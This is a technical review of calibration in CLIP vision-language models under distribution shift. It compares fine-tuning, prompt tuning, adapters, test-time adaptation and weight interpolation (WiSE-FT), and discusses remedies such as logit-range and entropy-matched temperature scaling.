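Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned pretrained encoders are better calibrated on shifted data than networks trained from scratch. This is consistent with the results above, which compare fine-tuned models with zero-shot models instead. For example, a fine-tuned model with an ECE of 0.15 on shifted data would be better calibrated than a network trained from scratch with an ECE of 0.25, but worse calibrated than a zero-shot model with an ECE of 0.07.

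Given the mechanism, this order should be common. Training from scratch also uses cross-entropy, usually for longer, and fine-tuning adds the same kind of overconfidence to a model that starts with better features. Zero-shot CLIP is not fine-tuned.

None of these studies compared zero-shot, fine-tuned and from-scratch models using the same architecture and task, so the full ranking is untested. The evidence that fine-tuning worsens calibration relative to zero-shot CLIP comes mainly from ImageNet, a much larger task than those on which pretraining clearly beat training from scratch. On ImageNet, pretraining's advantage could be small or absent.

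The relevant comparison for a developer depends on whether the zero-shot model is accurate enough to use. If it isn't, as may be the case for grading eye disease from retinal photographs, the realistic alternative to fine-tuning is training from scratch. For everyday objects, the zero-shot model is a serious option, and the choice should depend on the expected shift. In Oh and colleagues' results, standard fine-tuning raised accuracy by ten points and ECE by 0.09 on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2. On sketches, it raised accuracy by less than one point and ECE by 0.17.

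## Prompt tuning, adapters and test-time adaptation

Many developers freeze both of CLIP's encoders and adjust a much smaller component. This takes less compute than retraining the whole image encoder and needs only a few labelled images, or none. Some of these methods nearly preserve the zero-shot model's calibration, but most make the model more overconfident on shifted images, and some methods that use no labels are among the worst.

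### How the methods work

Prompt tuning changes the text that CLIP compares with an image. A prompt such as "a photo of a dog" enters the text encoder as a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word. CoOp, a widely used method, replaces the vectors for "a photo of a" with vectors learned from labelled images by minimizing cross-entropy. The learned vectors need not correspond to real words. Tuning changes the class embeddings but leaves the image embeddings fixed.

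Adapters are small trainable components that transform the outputs of the frozen encoders. CLIP-Adapter, for example, passes an embedding through a few extra layers and blends the result with the original embedding.

Test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled test images themselves. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) makes 64 altered versions of each test image, averages CLIP's predictions over the versions on which it is most confident, and takes one training step on the prompt to lower the entropy of that average:

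$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) tunes the prompt on each test image to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions. It then classifies the image and resets the prompt for the next one. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Entropy doesn't depend on the true class, so TPT can lower its loss by becoming more confident in a wrong answer.

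### Accuracy and calibration on shifted images

Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, compared all three approaches. They trained the prompts and adapters on 16 labelled images from each ImageNet class and tested them on the ImageNet shifts other than ObjectNet. These are the averages for CLIP ViT-B/16:

| Method | Type | Accuracy | ECE |
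|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | 0.572 | 0.048 |
| CoOp | prompt | 0.584 | 0.066 |
| CoCoOp | prompt that varies with the image | 0.597 | 0.048 |
| MaPLe | prompts for both encoders | 0.601 | 0.041 |
| CLIP-Adapter | adapter | 0.506 | 0.078 |
| TaskRes | adapter on the class embeddings | 0.580 | 0.075 |
| TIP-Adapter | adapter with stored examples | 0.359 | 0.636 |
| TPT | test-time | 0.609 | 0.118 |

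CoOp and TaskRes gained about a point of accuracy and became worse calibrated. TPT was the most accurate and had about two and a half times the zero-shot ECE. With a ResNet-50 encoder, every method Murugesan and colleagues tested had a higher ECE than the zero-shot model, though CoCoOp's was close (0.077 against 0.072).

TIP-Adapter and CLIP-Adapter, the two worst adapters, probably failed in different ways. TIP-Adapter's ECE almost equals its error rate of 0.641, as ViTamin-L's did, so its confidence was probably near 1 on nearly every image. Its ECE was only 0.190 with the ResNet-50, so the settings may have been wrong for the ViT. CLIP-Adapter lost 6.5 points of accuracy while its ECE rose by only 0.030, so the drop in accuracy alone could explain its worse calibration.

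CoOp harmed calibration much less than full fine-tuning, which nearly tripled ECE on these four test sets in the experiments of Nam and colleagues. But they trained on all of ImageNet, while CoOp was trained on only 16,000 images. CoOp also fits the task less closely. Its ImageNet accuracy was 71.4% in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2025), compared with about 83% for the fully fine-tuned model. The comparison therefore can't show whether CoOp's overconfidence is milder because of the small number of trained parameters, the small training set or the weaker fit.

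In-distribution tests are as misleading here as they were for full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that CoOp had lower calibration error than the zero-shot model on ImageNet (0.011 against 0.019) but higher error on the shifted sets (0.072 against 0.048).

### The range of the logits

Earlier work on ordinary classifiers attributed overconfidence to a growing logit norm, the square root of the sum of the squared logits. Murugesan and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity for adapted CLIP models is the logit range, the largest logit minus the smallest.

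The paper's argument starts from two properties of the softmax. Adding the same positive number to a set of positive logits increases their norm but leaves every probability unchanged. Multiplying the logits by a number above 1 widens their range and always raises the confidence. The paper's measurements fit this argument, since adapted models often had a smaller logit norm than the zero-shot model but a wider range. Cross-entropy training favors larger logits when it is used to train prompts and adapters, as it does in full fine-tuning.

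The remedy they found most reliable is sample-adaptive logit scaling (SaLS). For each test image, it runs both the adapted model and the zero-shot model. If $R$ is the range of the adapted logits $l_k$ and $R^{\mathrm{zs}}$ is the range of the zero-shot logits $l^{\mathrm{zs}}_k$, the new logits are

$$l'_k = \frac{R^{\mathrm{zs}}}{R}\Bigl(l_k - \min_j l_j\Bigr) + \min_j l^{\mathrm{zs}}_j.$$

The terms that are the same for every class don't affect the softmax, so SaLS is equivalent to temperature scaling with a separate temperature, $R/R^{\mathrm{zs}}$, for each image. It needs no labelled data and, like any temperature scaling, leaves accuracy unchanged.

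Here is an example with three classes:

| | Logits | Norm | Range | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 24, 23, 21 | 39.3 | 3 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 |
| Adapted | 22, 19, 16 | 33.2 | 6 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 |
| Rescaled | 24, 22.5, 21 | 39.0 | 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 |

Adaptation reduces the logit norm here but still raises confidence from 0.71 to 0.95, because the logit range doubles. Rescaling divides the adapted logits by a temperature of 2, which restores the zero-shot range and lowers confidence to 0.79. Confidence stays above the zero-shot value because the middle logit is now further below the top one, and the range depends only on the highest and lowest logits.

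On the shifted ImageNet sets, SaLS lowered CoOp's ECE from 0.066 to 0.049, TaskRes's from 0.075 to 0.062 and CLIP-Adapter's from 0.078 to 0.044, but left TIP-Adapter's at 0.444. Narrowing the logit range can also worsen calibration. When Murugesan and colleagues shrank the logits to half the zero-shot range, the ECE of CoOp with a ResNet-50 rose from 0.078 to 0.244, presumably because the model had become underconfident.

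The success of SaLS is only weak evidence that a wider logit range caused the miscalibration, because lowering an overconfident model's confidence improves its calibration whatever made it overconfident. For example, SaLS improved CLIP-Adapter's calibration a good deal, even though lost accuracy could explain all of CLIP-Adapter's miscalibration.

### Higher confidence in the same answer

Test-time adaptation allows a cleaner test because each adapted prediction can be compared with the zero-shot prediction for the same image. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, selected the ImageNet-A images whose predicted class did not change after adaptation. Accuracy on these images stays the same, so any increase in ECE must come from changes in confidence.

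The methods studied were TPT and several newer ones, including TPS, TDA and DPE. TPS shifts the class embeddings for each image. TDA stores test images that the model classifies with high confidence and compares later images with them. DPE keeps updating a typical image embedding and a typical text embedding for each class.

| Method | Share of images with the same predicted class | Rise in mean confidence | Rise in ECE |
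|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 0.83 | 0.129 | 0.105 |
| TDA | 0.90 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| TPS | 0.66 | 0.297 | 0.203 |
| DPE | 0.61 | 0.295 | 0.192 |

These methods therefore left the predicted class unchanged for most images but raised the confidence assigned to it. Across methods and datasets, calibration worsened most where entropy fell furthest below the zero-shot level.

Jiang and colleagues use this in zero-shot-anchored entropy calibration (ZAEC). If the adapted prediction for an image has lower entropy than the zero-shot prediction, ZAEC raises the temperature until the two entropies are equal. Otherwise it changes nothing. In the three-class example, matching the zero-shot entropy of 0.71 takes a temperature of about 2.35 and gives a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.79 after matching the range. Entropy depends on all the probabilities, so a change in the middle logit affects it.

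The two remedies differ much more on real data. These figures are averages over the same four ImageNet shifts for CLIP ViT-B/16. The fitted temperature column gives results for ordinary temperature scaling on labelled source data.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, SaLS | ECE, fitted temperature | ECE, ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.572 | 0.050 | | | |
| TPT | 0.598 | 0.121 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.056 |
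| TDA | 0.585 | 0.109 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| TPS | 0.632 | 0.285 | 0.251 | 0.141 | 0.082 |
| DPE | 0.639 | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.108 | 0.067 |

Matching the logit range removed less than a fifth of the error for every method in the table, while matching the entropy removed about half to nearly three quarters. A wider range therefore describes, at best roughly, how test-time adaptation changes the logits. This isn't surprising with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, since the range depends on the smallest logit, which belongs to a class with almost no predicted probability.

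None of the corrected models had an ECE as low as zero-shot CLIP's. But DPE with ZAEC was 6.7 percentage points more accurate, and its ECE was only 0.017 higher, a trade-off many users would accept.

### Starting from a flatter prompt

Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, change the starting point of TPT and leave its predictions uncorrected. They connect overconfidence with sharpness, the largest increase in the loss that a small change to the prompt can cause:

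$$\max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \varepsilon) - L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the prompt and $\rho$ limits the size of the change. Their method, flatness-aware prompt pretraining (FPP), prepares a new starting prompt before any test image arrives. It penalises prompts whose class embeddings move when random noise is added, and also penalises moving the embeddings away from those of the original prompt. It needs no images. TPT then runs as usual.

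Jang and colleagues compared it with two earlier variants, C-TPT and O-TPT, which add a penalty during the test-time step to spread the class embeddings further apart.

| Method | Accuracy, four shifts | ECE, four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.572 | 0.050 |
| TPT | 0.600 | 0.120 |
| C-TPT | 0.596 | 0.058 |
| O-TPT | 0.578 | 0.049 |
| FPP | 0.595 | 0.046 |

FPP kept nearly all of TPT's accuracy gain and removed the calibration error that TPT added. O-TPT was about as well calibrated as FPP but lost most of the accuracy gain.

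The evidence that flatness is the cause is mixed. On ten specialised datasets, Jang and colleagues divided the adapted prompts into three groups by sharpness, and the flatter groups had lower ECE. When they combined TPT with SAM, a standard training method that seeks flat regions, ECE fell from 0.117 to 0.042, but accuracy also fell by three points. However, ASAM, a variant of SAM, produced slightly flatter prompts than O-TPT (a sharpness of 1.12 against 1.16) and had more than twice its ECE (0.098 against 0.045), so sharpness can't be the whole explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that TPT takes only one step, which can't raise confidence very far if the class embeddings hardly respond to changes in the prompt.

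### New classes are a different problem

CLIP takes class names as text, so a developer can tune a prompt on some classes and then use it with others. This is a different problem from shifted data because the new images may come from the same source as the training images. A method can do well on one problem and badly on the other.

Wang and colleagues split the classes in each of 11 datasets in half, tuned prompts on one half with 16 images per class, and tested the prompts on both halves. They tested CoOp and also KgCoOp, which adds a penalty for moving the class embeddings away from those of the hand-written prompt.

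| Model | Accuracy, trained classes | Accuracy, new classes | ECE, trained classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.695 | 0.743 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| CoOp | 0.830 | 0.617 | 0.031 | 0.146 |
| KgCoOp | 0.823 | 0.722 | 0.058 | 0.045 |
| CoOp with DOR | 0.832 | 0.720 | 0.027 | 0.065 |

They explain the results by the distances between class embeddings. The image embeddings are fixed, so cross-entropy training can raise the probability of the right class only by moving the text embeddings, and it pushes them apart. The learned prompt is shared, so the embeddings of new classes spread out too, and the top logit stands further above the rest for every class. Accuracy rises along with confidence on trained classes, which keeps calibration good, but on new classes confidence rises without a matching gain in accuracy. KgCoOp holds the text embeddings in place and keeps confidence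 near the zero-shot level, which is about right for new classes but too low for the trained ones, where accuracy has risen by 13 points.

Their remedy, Dynamic Outlier Regularization (DOR), applies the restraint only to words outside the trained classes. In each training step, it takes a random batch of such nouns from WordNet, a large English dictionary database, and penalises any change in their embeddings. The choice of nouns matters little. In one comparison, ECE on new classes was 0.071 with nouns related to the task and 0.073 with random nouns.

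However, CoOp's calibration on new classes may have worsened more from lost accuracy than from added confidence. Its accuracy on them fell by 12.6 points, while its ECE rose by only 0.100 (10 points). Its mean confidence was at most 0.763 (accuracy plus ECE), and the zero-shot model's was between 0.697 and 0.789, so mean confidence may not have risen at all. DOR restored 10 points of accuracy, which could account for its whole improvement in ECE. Wang and colleagues show the gap between logits widening on a dataset of textures, so their mechanism is real in at least some cases, but the averages don't establish that it is the main cause.

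C-TPT and O-TPT also complicate the explanation, since both deliberately spread the class embeddings and yet improve calibration. Evidently the spread doesn't determine calibration by itself. In agreement with Wang and colleagues, Jang and colleagues prove that spreading the class embeddings lowers the expected entropy when image embeddings are scattered evenly in all directions. They attribute the better calibration to the way the penalty redirects the test-time step.

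Distance-aware calibration, which Wang, Wei and four others proposed in 2024, applies temperature scaling to new classes without changing the tuned prompt. The temperatures are based on the distances between class embeddings. According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, the method lowered the ECE on new classes from 0.125 to 0.070 for CoOp and from 0.058 to 0.046 for MaPLe, but raised it from 0.037 to 0.045 for KgCoOp. These results make sense if the method mostly lowers confidence, because KgCoOp has little excess confidence to remove.

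DOR also helps on shifted images, although Wang and colleagues did not design it for them. On the four ImageNet shifts, it reduced CoOp's ECE from 0.072 to 0.049 and raised accuracy from 57.7% to 59.7%.

### Where adapted models are better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP

On some test sets, adapted models are better calibrated than the zero-shot model. On ImageNet-R, Murugesan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.036 for zero-shot CLIP, 0.014 for CLIP-Adapter, 0.008 for TaskRes and 0.006 for CoOp. All three adapted models were worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on the other three test sets.

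This is probably because zero-shot CLIP is underconfident on ImageNet-R, so raising its confidence somewhat brings that confidence closer to its accuracy. The results of Jiang and colleagues are consistent with this. TDA had an ECE of 0.015 on ImageNet-R, and when ZAEC lowered TDA's confidence towards the zero-shot level, the ECE rose to 0.045. They report a similar case on Caltech101, where zero-shot CLIP is underconfident at most confidence levels. DPE reduced the ECE there from 0.051 to 0.017, and ZAEC raised it to 0.054.

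Averages over several shifted sets are less clear. In the first table of this section, MaPLe's ECE is 0.041, below the zero-shot model's 0.048. Wang and colleagues tested MaPLe on the same sets and got 0.052 without DOR and 0.046 with it, against the same zero-shot figure. A different training run or choice of bins could reverse differences this small. The same applies to FPP's average advantage of 0.004, which also combines large changes in opposite directions. Its ECE was lower than the zero-shot model's on ImageNet-A (0.054 against 0.086) and on sketches (0.026 against 0.050), but higher on ImageNet-R (0.071 against 0.036).

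The largest average improvement came from controlling the logit range during training. When Murugesan and colleagues trained MaPLe with its logits rescaled to the zero-shot range, its ECE on the four shifts fell to 0.036. Its accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 57.2% for zero-shot CLIP. The same procedure raised CLIP-Adapter's ECE from 0.078 to 0.125, so it isn't a safe default.

*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* also reports an improvement for MaPLe on these four sets, from 0.032 to 0.028. Its method rewards large and consistent gaps between the right class and the closest wrong class, and keeps the mean and spread of the class embeddings close to their original values. The comparison includes no zero-shot model. The paper lists separate results for trained and new classes, but MaPLe's accuracies in the two lists differ by at most 0.01 percentage points on every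 set, so they can hardly count as independent tests.

Adaptation usually raises confidence and often raises accuracy. Calibration improves if the zero-shot model was underconfident or if accuracy rises at least as fast as confidence, and otherwise it gets worse. This limits every remedy that uses the zero-shot model as its reference. SaLS and ZAEC can remove unjustified confidence added by adaptation, but without labels they cannot determine when the increase was justified.

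## Interpolating between pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Zero-shot CLIP is usually better calibrated on shifted data than fine-tuned CLIP, but fine-tuned CLIP is more accurate on the task's own data. In the most detailed measurements, averaging the two models' weights into a single network removed about two thirds of the calibration error that standard fine-tuning adds on the five ImageNet shifts. It removed much less of the error that two other fine-tuning methods add.

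### How WiSE-FT works

The method is known as WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, and comes from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. A developer first fine-tunes the zero-shot model in the usual way and keeps a copy of the original weights. Every weight then moves part of the way back to its original value:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

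where $\theta_0$ stands for the zero-shot weights, $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned weights and $\alpha$ for the mixing coefficient. If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.20 to 0.26, then $\alpha = 0.5$ sets it to 0.23. The formula can also be written as $\theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$, so interpolation keeps the direction of the change that fine-tuning made and reduces its size.

Interpolation requires the two models to have matching parameters. Standard fine-tuning of CLIP ensures this because it starts from the zero-shot model, with a head built from the class-name embeddings. The averaged network is the same size as either original and takes the same compute to run. Trying another value of $\alpha$ requires no further training.

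Wortsman and colleagues tested the method mainly on accuracy. These are their results for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at a higher image resolution, fine-tuned on ImageNet:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.766 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.705 | 0.768 | 0.795 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.890 | 0.798 | 0.894 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.777 | 0.654 | 0.799 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.609 | 0.579 | 0.647 |
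| ObjectNet | 0.691 | 0.633 | 0.711 |
| Average of the five shifts | 0.734 | 0.686 | 0.769 |

The averaged model was more accurate than both originals on every test set. On ImageNet-A, fine-tuning had lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, but the averaged model scored two points above the zero-shot model. Choosing the best $\alpha$ for the shifted sets raised their average accuracy only from 0.769 to 0.774, so Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when a developer knows nothing about the shift in advance.

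Averaging also made results less dependent on training details. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at two learning rates, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data. A developer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy could easily have picked the worse model. Averaging with the zero-shot weights recovered most of the accuracy on shifted data that was lost at the higher learning rate.

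The method requires a pretrained model that can do the task before fine-tuning, even if poorly. Zero-shot CLIP classified fewer than 30% of images correctly on satellite images and wildlife photographs from new places, but averaging its weights with those of the fine-tuned model still improved on the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The method also helped a vision transformer pretrained on labelled photographs instead of captioned images. Wortsman and colleagues built a zero-shot classifier for this model by matching its pretraining classes to those of ImageNet.

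### Why the averaged network still works

If two good networks started from different random weights, averaging their weights typically produces a network that does no better than guessing. A unit that detects fur in one network may detect wheels in the other, so averaging combines unrelated weights.

Fine-tuned CLIP has the same starting point as zero-shot CLIP, and fine-tuning doesn't move it far. Wortsman and colleagues found that on ImageNet and all five shifts, accuracy along the path between the two satisfied

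$$\mathrm{Acc}\bigl((1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1\bigr) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1).$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of choosing a model at random for each image, with probability $\alpha$ of using the fine-tuned model and the zero-shot model otherwise. The averaged network was always at least as accurate as this random choice, and for some values of $\alpha$ it was more accurate than both models.

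*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned CLIP twice from the same zero-shot weights and measured loss and error across the plane in weight space that contains all three models. Both formed a basin, on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets, and none of the three models was at the lowest point. A straight line between any two of them therefore stayed within the low-loss region. This can fail at high learning rates, which sometimes push a model out of the basin.

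The basin explains why averaging is safe, but not why it helps so much on shifted images. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) report that the averaged model correctly classifies many images that both originals get wrong. They attribute this to the two models relying on different spurious features, which accompany a class in the training data but not elsewhere, such as sand behind camels. Suppose a brown dog stands on grass. One model relies partly on the background and gives dog, cow and camel the logits 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other relies partly on the fur and gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but the averaged logits are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which favour dog. This happens because both models count the animal's shape towards dog, while their misleading features favour different classes.

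In a simulation, Lin and colleagues gave each of two models two reliable features and three unreliable ones, with no features in common. Under a severe shift, each model was 86.6% accurate and their average was 97.4% accurate.

### Margins in the original experiments

Wortsman and colleagues compared the two models' confidence using the margin, the difference between the largest and second-largest logits. They preferred margins to probability-based measures because the averaging happens before the softmax.

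In a simpler form of fine-tuning that trains only the last layer, averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the logits. In this setting, the zero-shot model had larger margins on shifted data and the fine-tuned model had larger margins on ImageNet, so when the two disagreed, the average tended to follow the model that was better on that kind of image. On most of the shifts, the average followed the zero-shot prediction in these disagreements more often than the fine-tuned one.

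This appears to contradict the finding that fine-tuning makes CLIP more confident on shifted images. The results probably differ because full fine-tuning changes the image encoder, while training only the last layer does not. Lin and colleagues found that a fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 was highly overconfident on shifted data, with an accuracy of 0.37 and a mean confidence above 0.7 on ImageNet-A. A fully fine-tuned model can therefore strongly influence the average on the images where it is least reliable.

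Margins alone can't show whether either model is calibrated, so the effect of WiSE-FT on calibration needs separate measurements.

### How much calibration interpolation restores

Oh and colleagues provide the most direct measurements. They averaged the weights of zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 with those of versions they had fine-tuned on ImageNet by three methods: standard fine-tuning, FLYP (which keeps CLIP's contrastive loss) and LP-FT (which trains the head before the whole model). The table gives averages over the five ImageNet shifts, on which the zero-shot model had 0.584 accuracy and 0.074 ECE.

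| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, averaged | ECE, fine-tuned | ECE, averaged | Share of added ECE removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.575 | 0.624 | 0.219 | 0.121 | 67% |
| FLYP | 0.594 | 0.634 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 28% |
| LP-FT | 0.599 | 0.616 | 0.147 | 0.140 | 10% |

The last column compares the drop in ECE from averaging with the increase from fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning, for example, raised ECE by 0.145, and averaging then lowered it by 0.098. Averaging raised accuracy and lowered ECE with all three methods, but none of the averaged models was as well calibrated as zero-shot CLIP.

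A developer could instead send a random two thirds of images to the zero-shot model and the rest to the standard fine-tuned model. The ECE of this combination can't exceed the weighted average of the two models' ECEs, so it would be at most 0.122 on the shifted sets, about the same as the averaged network's. But the combination would classify only 73% of ImageNet images and 58% of shifted images correctly, compared with 82% and 62% for the averaged network.

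For standard fine-tuning, higher accuracy and lower confidence contributed about equally to the drop in ECE. Accuracy on the shifted sets rose by 4.9 percentage points, and mean confidence fell by at least as much, from the earlier estimate of 0.794 to at most 0.745.

The accuracy gains of FLYP and LP-FT are more than enough to explain their better calibration, so there is no sign that averaging lowered their confidence. FLYP's accuracy rose by 4.0 points while its ECE fell by 0.031, and LP-FT's accuracy rose by 1.7 points while its ECE fell by 0.007.

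### An uncertainty about the mixing coefficient

These differences between methods may partly reflect the choice of $\alpha$. Oh and colleagues state that they picked the $\alpha$ with the lowest ECE on ImageNet for each method, but their results don't fit that rule. Averaging raised FLYP's ECE on ImageNet from 0.064 to 0.077. An $\alpha$ of 1 would have kept the ECE at 0.064, and an $\alpha$ of 0 would have given the zero-shot model's 0.057. Averaging for standard fine-tuning gave 0.071, which is also worse than the zero-shot model. Perhaps they selected $\alpha$ for accuracy, or considered only a few values in the middle of the range.

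The rule also seems badly suited to the purpose, since calibration on ImageNet is a poor predictor of calibration under shift. LP-FT's ImageNet ECE was already low, so the search probably moved its weights only slightly towards the zero-shot model. Its ECE changed by less than 0.014 on every test set, as expected if its $\alpha$ was close to 1.

LP-FT may also be harder to repair by averaging. Oh and colleagues started the LP-FT head from random weights, so it shares no starting point with the zero-shot model's head, which is built from class names. Tomihari and Sato found that training only the head of a language model makes the head's weights much larger. If the same happened here, the trained head would dominate the average even at $\alpha = 0.5$. Plotting ECE against $\alpha$ on the shifted sets for each fine-tuning method would show how much of the difference is due to the method and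 how much to the setting of $\alpha$.

### Interpolation compared with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is an even cheaper repair, since it needs neither the original weights nor a second copy of the model. Oh and colleagues fitted a temperature on ImageNet for each fine-tuned model. For standard fine-tuning, the two repairs gave these ECEs:

| Test set | Fine-tuned | Averaged with zero-shot | Temperature-scaled |
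|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.046 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.147 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.116 | 0.074 | 0.048 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.300 | 0.151 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.254 | 0.139 | 0.141 |
| ObjectNet | 0.275 | 0.153 | 0.182 |
| Average of the five shifts | 0.219 | 0.121 | 0.126 |

Temperature scaling and weight interpolation performed about equally well on average. Temperature scaling did better on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, where the fine-tuned model's calibration error was smallest. Interpolation did better on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, where that error was largest. Part of its advantage on those two datasets comes from higher accuracy, which rose by eight points on ImageNet-A.

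For LP-FT, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.147 to 0.098, while interpolation lowered it only to 0.140. Temperature scaling also gave a lower ECE than interpolation on all five shifts. FLYP can't be included in the comparison because the paper's temperature table lists the same figures for FLYP and the zero-shot model on every test set, to four decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error. For the same reason, those figures can't be used to judge how temperature scaling affects zero-shot CLIP.

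For Lipsum-FT, temperature scaling raised the average ECE on the shifted sets from 0.091 to 0.100, perhaps because the model was slightly underconfident on ImageNet.

For a developer with a standard fine-tuned model, interpolation is a better choice than temperature scaling for most purposes. Either method would be suitable if only calibration mattered, but interpolation also raises accuracy on the shifted sets from 57.5% to 62.4%, while temperature scaling leaves it unchanged.

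The developer can also average the weights and then fit a temperature to the averaged model. Tu and colleagues did this with four of OpenAI's CLIP models. The WiSE-FT models had slightly higher calibration error than zero-shot CLIP before temperature scaling, but their calibration recovered afterwards. LP-FT followed the same pattern, while FLYP stayed overconfident. The WiSE-FT result suggests that most of the miscalibration left after averaging is general overconfidence, which a single temperature can remove. Tu and colleagues show these results in a plot, so it is hard to tell exactly how close the averaged models came to the zero-shot ones.

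### When the fine-tuned model dominates the average

Miscalibration directly weakens interpolation. If one of the two models has much larger logits than the other, it largely determines the prediction of the average.

An example with two classes makes this clear. Call the right class's logit minus the wrong class's logit the margin, so that a positive margin means a correct answer, and assume that the logits average in roughly the same way as the weights. Suppose the zero-shot model has a margin of +1.5 on a shifted image and the fine-tuned model has a margin of −2.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average has a margin of

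$$0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times (-2.5) = -0.5,$$

so it is wrong. If the fine-tuned margin is twice as large as it should be, halving it before averaging gives

$$0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times (-1.25) = +0.125,$$

and the average is right.

The average still predicts the wrong class, but it is better calibrated because its confidence is 0.62, compared with 0.92 for the fine-tuned model. When the two models agree, with margins of +1.5 and +4.5, the average has a confidence of 0.95. Interpolation therefore lowers confidence most on images where the models disagree, which are also the images where a mistake is more likely, whereas a single temperature rescales the margins on all images by the same factor.

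Shrinking the fine-tuned model's margin can make a correct prediction wrong. If the zero-shot model is wrong with a margin of −1.5 and the fine-tuned model is right with a margin of +2.5, the plain average is right, but halving the fine-tuned margin before averaging gives the wrong answer. Shrinking helps on data where the fine-tuned model is overconfident.

The assumption that logits average like weights is only approximate. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues derive an estimate of the difference in loss between a model with averaged weights and a pair of models with averaged logits:

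$$L_{\text{weights}} - L_{\text{logits}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2 L_{\text{weights}}}{d\alpha^2} + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[\Delta f]\right)$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the difference between the two models' logits, and the variance is taken over classes, weighted by the averaged model's probabilities. The factor $\beta$ multiplies the logits, so it is an inverse temperature. The first term favours averaging the weights when the loss along the path is basin-shaped. The second always favours averaging the logits, but it is small when the two models are similar or the averaged model is very confident. The estimate agreed well with measured differences between pairs of fine-tuned models, except at the highest learning rate, so the example should be fairly reliable when the learning rate for fine-tuning is not too high.

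Where the approximation fails, averaging the weights may lower confidence more than the example suggests. Lin and colleagues expand the output of a two-layer network around its pretrained weights. Fine-tuning changes the logits partly through each layer separately and partly through both layers changing together. Interpolating with $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the change in each layer, which halves the separate contributions but quarters the joint one. If the joint contribution helps make the fine-tuned logits so large, interpolation removes more than half of the excess.

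### Experiments on reducing the imbalance

Lin and colleagues prove that a version of the dominance problem occurs in their simplified model, where each network uses two reliable and three unreliable features. When the fine-tuned network's logits are more than five times too large, the pretrained network has little effect on the average's predictions beyond breaking ties. Under the simulation's severe shift, this lowers the average's accuracy by at least 3.4 percentage points.

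Balanced averaging (BANG) makes the fine-tuned model less confident by training it with label smoothing and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. It then averages the fine-tuned weights with those of zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet, averaged | Five shifts, fine-tuned alone | Five shifts, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.817 | 0.538 | 0.630 |
| Label smoothing | 0.821 | 0.543 | 0.639 |
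| Mixup | 0.815 | 0.568 | 0.647 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 0.816 | 0.566 | 0.649 |

With both Mixup and label smoothing, the averaged model was 1.9 points more accurate on shifted data than ordinary WiSE-FT and about equally accurate on ImageNet. This result alone doesn't prove that lower confidence caused the improvement, because the two techniques also made the fine-tuned model 2.8 points more accurate on the shifted data before averaging.

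A further experiment separates the two explanations. Lin and colleagues divided the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by various constants, then averaged it with the zero-shot model. The averaged model was nearly as accurate as BANG, even though the fine-tuned model had received no further training. This is good evidence that the size of the fine-tuned model's outputs, and not only their quality, had been limiting the average's accuracy.

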